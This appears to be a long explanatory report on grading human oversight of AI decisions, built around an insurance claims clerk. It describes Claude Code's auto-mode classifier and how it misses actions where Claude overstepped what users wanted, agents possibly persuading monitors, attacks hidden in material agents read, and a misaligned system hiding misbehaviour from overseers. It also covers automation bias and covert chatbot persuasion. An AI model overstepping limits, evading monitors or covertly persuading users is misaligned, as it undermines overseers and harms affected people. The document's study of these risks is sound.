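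Product features show which grades are possible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and five let users watch critical actions live. Five others gave the user no way to intervene once a task had started. Six showed only a summary of the agent's reasoning without a detailed record of its tool use, which gives an auditor little to check. A stop button qualifies an agent for the first grade only if someone is there to use it, which is doubtful for the agents in the survey that start work by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes.

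The grades do not rank systems by safety. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 system with a well-tested way of shutting down safely may be less dangerous than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person. Their T4 example is a model that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules, too fast for anyone to watch. A spending limit also works at any hour, but it only caps the money lost. It does not help a patient whose claim the system wrongly refuses, though an audit might catch that refusal. An insurer can have several of these protections, so the grader should list all that apply.

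Some agents also stop to ask when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. If the claims system refers only doubtful refusals to the clerk, those refusals fall under human approval and the rest do not, so the system determines which refusals she reviews.

### Review by a second AI system

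In coding agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, another AI system can approve actions in place of a person. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

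According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can read files and edit most files within its project without review. A few actions need the user's approval, including any for which the user has written a rule requiring it. Most other actions go to a second model, called the classifier, which allows or blocks each one before it runs. One coding session can therefore include some actions reviewed by a person, some by a model and some by neither.

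The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work.

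Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic wrote that auto mode would be a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval, but arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed every action carefully.

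### Standing permissions

Many users were already letting some commands run without review well before auto mode became the default. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Some of these rules were narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. It does not specify whether those are percentages of all active users, in which case 48% of active users had in effect waived approval for shell commands, or only of those with rules, in which case about 24% had.

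At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic also reports that users approved 97% of the requests they did see, though this figure needs careful interpretation.

Because of these settings, the same change of default had opposite effects on different users. Auto mode sets aside the broadest standing permissions, so a user who had allowed every command gained a check. A user who had been reading each request and then accepted the new default no longer decided whether to approve each one. A grader who knows only that a company "moved to auto mode" cannot tell which of these happened.

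### Comparing sessions under the two modes

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm meant roughly deleting rows from a live company database, or worse. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

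Auto mode was optional at the time, so sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have differed in their users and their work. Kunsman leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage, regardless of who reviews them. The bias could also run in the other direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and a longer session gives an agent more time to do harm.

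A separate problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto sessions. Then 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. To compare the modes reliably, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to them randomly and count the harm in all sessions or in a random sample.

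Other tests also favour auto mode. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. The safety company Apollo Research tried artificial attacks on the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that automated checks work better than constant clicking. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists attacks hidden in material the agent reads. He prefers a limit fixed in advance that keeps agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

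### Whether a check by AI counts as review

There is a good case for counting the classifier's check as review. Review exists to stop bad actions, and the classifier examines a specific action before it takes effect and can block it. If a tired clerk stops one wrongful refusal in ten and a second AI system stops nine in ten, patients are better off with the second system. A scheme that marked the insurer down for switching would encourage it to keep the clerk. People also still set rules. Users of Claude Code can forbid some actions outright, and if a user tells the agent to wait for a review before releasing software, the classifier treats that as a reason to block the release.

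One objection is that no person makes the decision. At the claims office, a refusal could go from one AI system through another to the patient without anyone at the insurer knowing about it. The two systems may also make the same mistakes. Claude Code's classifier is by default another Claude model, and hiding the agent's explanations from it prevents persuasion but doesn't stop both models from missing the same problem. The software also condenses long conversations and may drop the user's message telling the agent to wait. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", which in auto mode includes many actions the user never saw.

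A grade of authority should count actions in auto mode as unreviewed, because no person examined them first. A lower error rate does not change that. Still, grouping auto mode with an agent that has no checks would be misleading. The grader can record "unreviewed, checked by AI", name the checking model and report how many bad actions it stops in tests. Decisions that return to the user after repeated blocks should be listed separately as human approval, if the user is there to answer.

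## Grading advice

Advisory use is the lowest of the three levels, but a memo can still determine the outcome. Suppose the memo on the $350 blood test gives the clerk two options, pay or refuse, and omits a third, asking the doctor why the patient needed the test. She considers both options fairly and refuses, though she would have written to the doctor if the idea had come up.

An adviser can steer her in other ways too. It can frame the claim in terms of waste, which makes refusal look responsible, or in terms of a patient in pain. It also supplies the facts, so she may be checking its recommendation against a summary it wrote. If she can ask it questions, it can also argue with her. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a recommendation can have serious effects even when the system takes no action itself.

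### Options and framing

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements adds the company that trains the model as a third party to the relationship between manager and adviser. That company limits which recommendations the model will produce, and the organisation that buys access can neither see nor change these limits. Park tested how restrictive they are.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, one of which was the cautious or principled choice that developers' training tends to favour. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the contamination or stop to find the source. Park put every dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: demands from shareholders, threats from competitors and looming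 bankruptcy. The models were small versions of GPT and Claude, plus Meta's Llama before and after the training that steers a model towards its developer's values.

Before that training, Llama favoured the principled option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its majority choice in 20 of 30 tests. After training, it favoured the principled option in 19 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its majority choice in 5 of 57 tests. GPT and Claude chose the principled option every time when the wording was neutral. Pressure reversed GPT's choice in 15 of 60 tests and Claude's in one of 60.

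Park also had the two versions of Llama rank five interests in eight general decisions, such as how to cut costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%, compared with 28% and 42% for the trained version. Both were about equally far from giving all five interests the same weight, so a manager who asked either one for a ranking would have received priorities that nobody at the company had chosen.

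The experiments show that an adviser's recommendations can lean one way and resist correction, but they don't show that managers follow those recommendations, because no human decision-makers took part. Park also supplied both options in every dilemma, so the claim that an adviser gains power by choosing the options rests on economic theory, not on these results. Some of the rigidity is welcome, since most people would want a model to keep recommending that a contaminated food plant stop production. Graders can still learn from the experiments that instructions may not correct a lean. An insurer can check by giving the memo system the same past claims in several wordings and counting how often its recommendation changes.

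Doctors' use of AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses shows how hard it is to detect a menu's influence. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of research, covers a study of 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians could see such a list. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits, and the system's first suggestion in 60.9%. This could be agenda-setting on a large scale, or it could equally be that a good list contained the diagnoses clinicians would have reached anyway. Distinguishing influence from agreement requires knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the list.

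### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a measure for this, called weight of advice. It is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the clerk first thinks that a policy covers $300 of a bill. The memo's figure is $100, and after reading it she settles on $220. She has moved $80 of the $200 between her first figure and the memo's, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the memo and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

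*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which people gave advice from a personal AI assistant an average weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert 0.44. The researchers left out cases where the advice was very close to the first forecast, and they capped the scores at 0 and 1. Without these steps, a small gap between the forecast and the advice can produce an absurd weight. If the clerk's first figure is $300, the memo's is $298, and she settles on $290 for reasons of her own, the formula gives a weight of 5. When the researchers instead fitted one weight to the forecasts as a group, the personal assistant's was 0.55, so a grader should compare only figures calculated in the same way.

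The measure works for amounts and probabilities. When the clerk must choose between paying and refusing, the nearest equivalent is how often she changes her decision when the memo recommends the opposite.

Neither version detects influence that comes before the first estimate. If the clerk forms her view from the system's summary, which omits the bone pain, she may already agree with the recommendation before she reads it, and the formula then cannot measure the system's influence. So the grader also needs to find out whether she has an independent source, such as the doctor's original notes, and how often she opens it.

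A clerk who gives a weight of 0.9 to an adviser that is nearly always right may be doing her job well, so a high weight is not in itself a fault. The grade depends on what she does when the adviser is wrong, and graders can test this by deliberately giving her some wrong advice.

### Trials of wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan did this with doctors in the summer of 2025, in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, other reference material or neither. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the AI's advice,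 according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for practising doctors.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases came with flawed advice, so if the errors lowered scores only in those cases, they lowered them by an average of about 28 points.

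The comparison group, however, received correct advice rather than no advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from help the second group missed, and the rest from harm caused by the errors. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. An insurer running its own test should include clerks who decide the same claims without memos.

Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures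 were 82.3% and 45.5%. A study of radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a smaller effect. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments with a correct AI risk estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one, and the most junior residents lost the most accuracy.

Other experiments found much lower figures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 young people with some university education in nine countries. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a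 correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

These percentages are low partly because of what the researchers divided by. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. If the AI wrongly contradicted a correct expert in, say, 100 of them, the experts gave way in 38% of those cases. The aircraft figures also appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. To measure how often wrong advice gets through, a grader should count only cases where the advice was wrong and the person would otherwise have been right.

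Skill probably explains some of the remaining variation. The cadets could check each aircraft against a printed guide, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right. The comparison group had the same guide but got only 52% right, barely better than guessing, so they lost little by changing an answer. The radiologists also had an independent source, the mammogram itself, but many still followed the suggestion. An independent source protects a decision only if the person can interpret it and trusts their own reading over the machine's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, also appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

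### Persuasion

Unlike a memo, a chatbot can answer the clerk's doubts as she raises them, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI is more persuasive in conversation than skilled people are. Their experiments covered nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average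 gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21.

The advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. A long memo full of precise but wrong details might therefore persuade the clerk more than a short, correct one, though these experiments did not test decisions about insurance claims.

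*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for a month and then divided them at random. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the margin of error included zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

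The secret instructions had few chances to influence users. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were short. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others but did not change their minds more. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

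Timing explains part of the gap between 1 point and 21. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. When they contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations in a new round of giving.

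For an adviser that people consult for years, the two studies bear on different dangers. The covert trial is fairly reassuring about slow drift, such as a clerk coming to believe that vitamin D tests are usually wasteful because of asides in memos about other things, since weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. It is much less reassuring about the clerk's decisions on the claims themselves. The chatbot had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but every memo is about the decision in front of the clerk. It doesn't help that the effect fades, because the refusal goes out the same afternoon and a later change of mind won't reverse it. Neither study followed people who use one adviser daily at work, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

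Persuasive power also depends on the system's goal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot adviser, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. The AI fundraiser in the other experiment was explicitly instructed to bring in money, which may explain why the two experiments had different results. This result gives graders a reason not to measure a system's influence by surveying staff about trust.

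### The case for keeping advice at the bottom

People can ignore advice, and often do. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, complain that medical "decision support" usually gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement, but they also report that clinicians frequently dismiss such tools out of frustration or mistrust. In the aircraft experiment, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of specialists whose patients had used an AI system before the visit and those whose patients had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic, but weaker evidence about errors, because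 the notes would also look alike if the AI mostly suggested what the doctors were going to do anyway.

The clerk can realistically ignore a memo only if she has the time and knowledge to reach her own view. Ten minutes per claim with the doctor's notes open is enough for that, but if she has one minute and only the memo, she can disagree in principle but has nothing to base the disagreement on.

A second adviser might supply that basis. When participants in the forecasting experiment saw advice from a personal assistant and a company's AI system together, the fitted weights were 0.28 for the personal assistant, 0.37 for the company's system and 0.35 for their own first forecast. The company's system alone had received 0.65. People therefore relied on AI for the same 65% of the answer but split it between two advisers, though the estimates are imprecise. Splitting the weight helps if the two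 advisers make different mistakes. In Park's dilemmas, GPT and Claude gave the same recommendation in every neutral trial, so consulting both would not have given a manager a different opinion. Comparison works best when the advisers come from different developers and draw on different records, or when one of them is a colleague.

The last safeguard is that people notice when an adviser fails and stop listening to it. This works for weather forecasts, because everyone finds out the next day whether they were right, but it works poorly for refused claims. Cigna estimates that very few patients appeal, and a clerk who hears about only a fraction of the wrong refusals will think her adviser is much better than it is. Overpayments could be even less visible, since few patients complain about them.

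Advice deserves the lowest grade when the clerk can form her own view, has a source that doesn't depend on the system, and learns of bad results soon enough to change how she treats the next memo.

### When to grade advice higher

A grader should treat advisory use as human approval for a given kind of decision in either of these cases:

- In a test with deliberately wrong advice, the person follows it more than half the time, counting only cases that she would otherwise have got right.
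- Nobody has run such a test, and the person does not regularly use any source of facts apart from the system.

The threshold of one half is a convention, but above it a mistake by the adviser is more likely than not to become a mistake by the institution. A high weight of advice should not raise a grade by itself, because it also occurs when people sensibly follow a good adviser. The formal level should stay on record next to the higher grade, as "advisory use, graded as human approval", because the system still cannot act without the clerk.

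Suppose the insurer takes 20 old claims that clerks decided correctly without memos, and plants wrong recommendations in memos on those claims. One clerk reads the doctors' notes and follows five of the bad recommendations, so her use of the system keeps its advisory grade, and the grader reports that she followed 25% of them. Another clerk works from the summaries and follows 14, so the grader counts the system's advice to him as weak human approval.

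## Testing whether an approval is real

Planted mistakes can test approvals as well as advice. The test may be more important for approvals, because the clerk can agree to a finished decision with one click.

Zheng, Pan and Lan consider an approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the proposal or pass it to someone else. For an office that handles hundreds of proposals a day, a grader can turn this standard into five conditions and ask for a record of each. In the table, rejecting a proposal means overruling the system, even when the system proposed refusing a claim.

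| Condition | Record that would show it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk sees evidence that does not come from the system | Which documents she opened before deciding | She opens only the system's summary |
| She has time to judge it | Time spent on each proposal, next to the length of the file | Long files take her no longer than short ones |
| She has the skill to judge it | Her results on claims she decides without the system | She has not decided one unaided for a year |
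| She can reject a proposal without penalty | Her targets, and the steps each answer requires | Rejecting takes a written reason and approving takes a click |
| She sometimes does reject one | Her rejections and edits, and her answers to planted errors | She approves the planted errors |

The first four records show whether the clerk could have stopped a bad proposal. But even a clerk with plenty of time, long experience and the whole file may approve proposals without reading them. Her ordinary rejections are some evidence that she reads, but planted errors are better evidence, because the grader knows in advance which proposals she should reject.

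In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people tend to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a clerk who learns that her manager times her reviews can leave each file open without reading it.

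An insurer could plant errors without harming patients by taking old refusals that an outside reviewer overturned, changing the names, and putting them in the queue with sending switched off. The errors should be about as rare as real ones and appear at different hours. If every tenth proposal is planted, the clerk will soon be more alert than usual.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

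Anthropic published the results of such a test in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would default to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

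The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also compared people's decisions with the automated check's, command by command. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that the check allowed. The figures imply that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110, so adding a person to the check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Of the 116 commands that got past the check, people caught about 5%, well below their overall rate. People apparently tended to miss the same commands the check missed, which is discouraging for any insurer that relies on a clerk to catch its automated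 check's mistakes.

The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect approval fatigue, in which people who have answered too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. But each tester met only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, or how many testers were in each group. Fatigue is also not the main problem, since testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

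Because each tester saw only one planted command, the result can't show whether one tester in seven is always careful or every tester is careful one time in seven. The difference matters to an employer, who would need different reviewers in the first case and would need to redesign the job in the second.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because nothing of their own was at risk, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Permission requests also interrupted the coding they thought they were there to do, whereas a claims clerk's main work is reviewing proposals. She might do better than 13.6%, but her employer would have to test her to find out.

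Anthropic was also studying its own product, in an article written to justify a change to that product. "Clearly dangerous" commands are the kind its automated check is meant to block. The check did somewhat worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. Even at 89%, as Willison points out, the check lets 11% of dangerous commands through. An independent test with subtler commands might well find a smaller gap between people and software, but a gap of 75 percentage points is unlikely to disappear.

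Anyone who repeats the experiment should also count the harmless commands that testers reject, because a tester who rejected every command would stop all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. Anthropic gives no figure for how often its testers rejected harmless commands.

### Why people approve commands and reject plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

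Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone is just as consistent with careful review. If one request in 100 is bad, a user who rejects 3% could be stopping every bad one along with a few good ones. The evidence that people miss most dangerous commands comes from the experiment, which tested different people in an artificial setting.

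The 39% does rule out the explanation that people find it too awkward or too much trouble to say no to an AI system, since they often say no to plans. A plan comes before the work starts, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command arrives in the middle of the work, may be hard to read, and is one of dozens or hundreds that day. People seem to judge proposals better when they get fewer of them and each one concerns something they know about.

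Part of the difference may be unrelated to attention. Users often reject a plan to get it improved, and Claude's plans may also be wrong more often than its commands. Nobody has published a test in which users review plans with planted dangers, so we can't treat the 39% as the rate at which users catch bad plans.

Even so, the contrast gives an insurer a reason to move the clerk's approval to decisions where her judgement matters. She could decide once a month how the system should treat vitamin D tests, and then see only the claims that the rule doesn't settle. This arrangement is weak because a plan is the system's own account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Approving a plan protects the developer only if something checks that the agent follows it. Otherwise the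 grader should treat the later actions as unreviewed.

### What wears reviewers down

Mitchell and colleagues attribute reviewers' failures mainly to the job and only partly to the people doing it. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and remembering what the agent has already done. The agent also produces material faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its automated tests.

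When a system rarely makes mistakes, a reviewer who takes shortcuts is rarely wrong. Suppose the system gets 199 of every 200 refusals right. A clerk who approves them all unread is then right 99.5% of the time. If she approves 240 refusals a month, about one will be wrong, and since few patients appeal, she may never learn which. She therefore sees no evidence in her daily work that reading the files is worth the effort.

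Automation bias affects the clerk's decisions even on the cases she does read. People are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming a view of their own. Under human approval, the clerk sees the suggestion first unless the office arranges otherwise.

The slowest of these mechanisms is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, in which the better a machine does a job, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when most needed. A clerk who has approved the system's refusals for three years may no longer be able to tell a justified blood test from a wasteful one, and new clerks may never learn how.

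Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer trains an agent on what users accept, and tired users accept whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write smooth, confident summaries that discourage questions. They present this feedback loop as possible but have not shown it happening. It would be a particular concern with a misaligned system, which could confine its bad behaviour to whatever it predicts its overseer won't inspect.

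The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Decades of research on aircraft and other automation support the general claims about automation bias and loss of skill. The evidence about AI agents is newer, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts of being bored or losing track. Mitchell and colleagues synthesise such work and report no new experiment. A sceptic could reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that supervising an agent is different because the person has to authorise actions in a sequence that is still running, rather than only judge a document. Many Claude Code users have adapted by switching the approvals off.

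A clean incident record is weak evidence that a clerk's approvals are real. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and notes that this can happen long before any particular failure gets through.

### Whether to improve the review or stop relying on it

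In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that produce the risk scores some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

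On this view, the policies can do harm. A rule that permits an algorithm if a person makes the final decision makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, since officials can point to that person. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the decision. Without the rule, they might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

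Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could start. For a claims office, the obvious evidence would be results from tests with planted errors. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms outright or to let them decide without human oversight. The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though public approval of each system might be slow for an agency with hundreds of small ones.

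Others would say that bad review should be redesigned, and Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to do it. The clerk could record her own decision before she sees the system's, or receive related proposals together so that she can compare them. Her employer could limit her hours on the queue, have her decide some claims unaided to keep her skills up, and drop any target that rewards speed. Some measures on their list, such as breaks and rotation, work even when the clerk hasn't noticed that her attention is slipping.

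Experimental evidence supports the first idea. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants relied on wrong suggestions less than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may explain why software companies rarely offer them. The West Point cadets who seldom followed wrong advice about aircraft had also given their own answer first.

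Better explanations are a less promising remedy. Zheng, Pan and Lan report that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance, and Mitchell and colleagues add that these can make people trust a system more than they should. An explanation comes from the same source as the proposal, so it does not help meet the first condition in the table.

The evidence supports redesigning the queue to reduce errors, but it does not show that people using a redesigned queue would come anywhere near the automated check's 89% on dangerous commands. An insurer that claims to have fixed its review should be able to show results from planted-error tests run before and after the change.

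### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have also had to distinguish real approvals from nominal ones, because many rules apply only to fully automated decisions. The best-known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions are exempt if they are required by a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent, but under most of these exceptions the person has a right to have a human step in.

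Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities said in their guidance that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, so paying someone to click "approve" is not enough. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but there is no minimum for how often they must reject proposals.

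The EU Court of Justice extended the article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa calculated scores for how likely people were to repay, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The judgment is close to the distinction between formal and real authority, since the bank had the right to decide but the score largely settled the outcome. It could also apply to advisory systems. If a clerk almost always follows a company's memos, the company may be making decisions in the legal sense even if it never handles a claim itself.

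Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The act allows more automated decisions than the EU does, as long as people can contest them, but it keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A British health insurer would therefore still have good reason to show that its clerks' approvals are real.

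Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) instead governs design, requiring developers of high-risk AI to build systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do this at each decision. A developer could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the clerk could still approve 400 refusals an hour. It is uncertain whether the article applies to her, since the act's list of high-risk uses names risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not the handling of individual claims.

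The dates and wording of the EU rules need checking before anyone relies on them. The AI Act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the date its rules for most high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the Act's high-risk list. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR that month.

None of these laws sets a catch rate or a minimum time per case. A grader can use them to learn what an institution owes people, but an approval step can meet their requirements and still stop very few bad proposals.

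### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PXDX system shows how the five conditions work in practice. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

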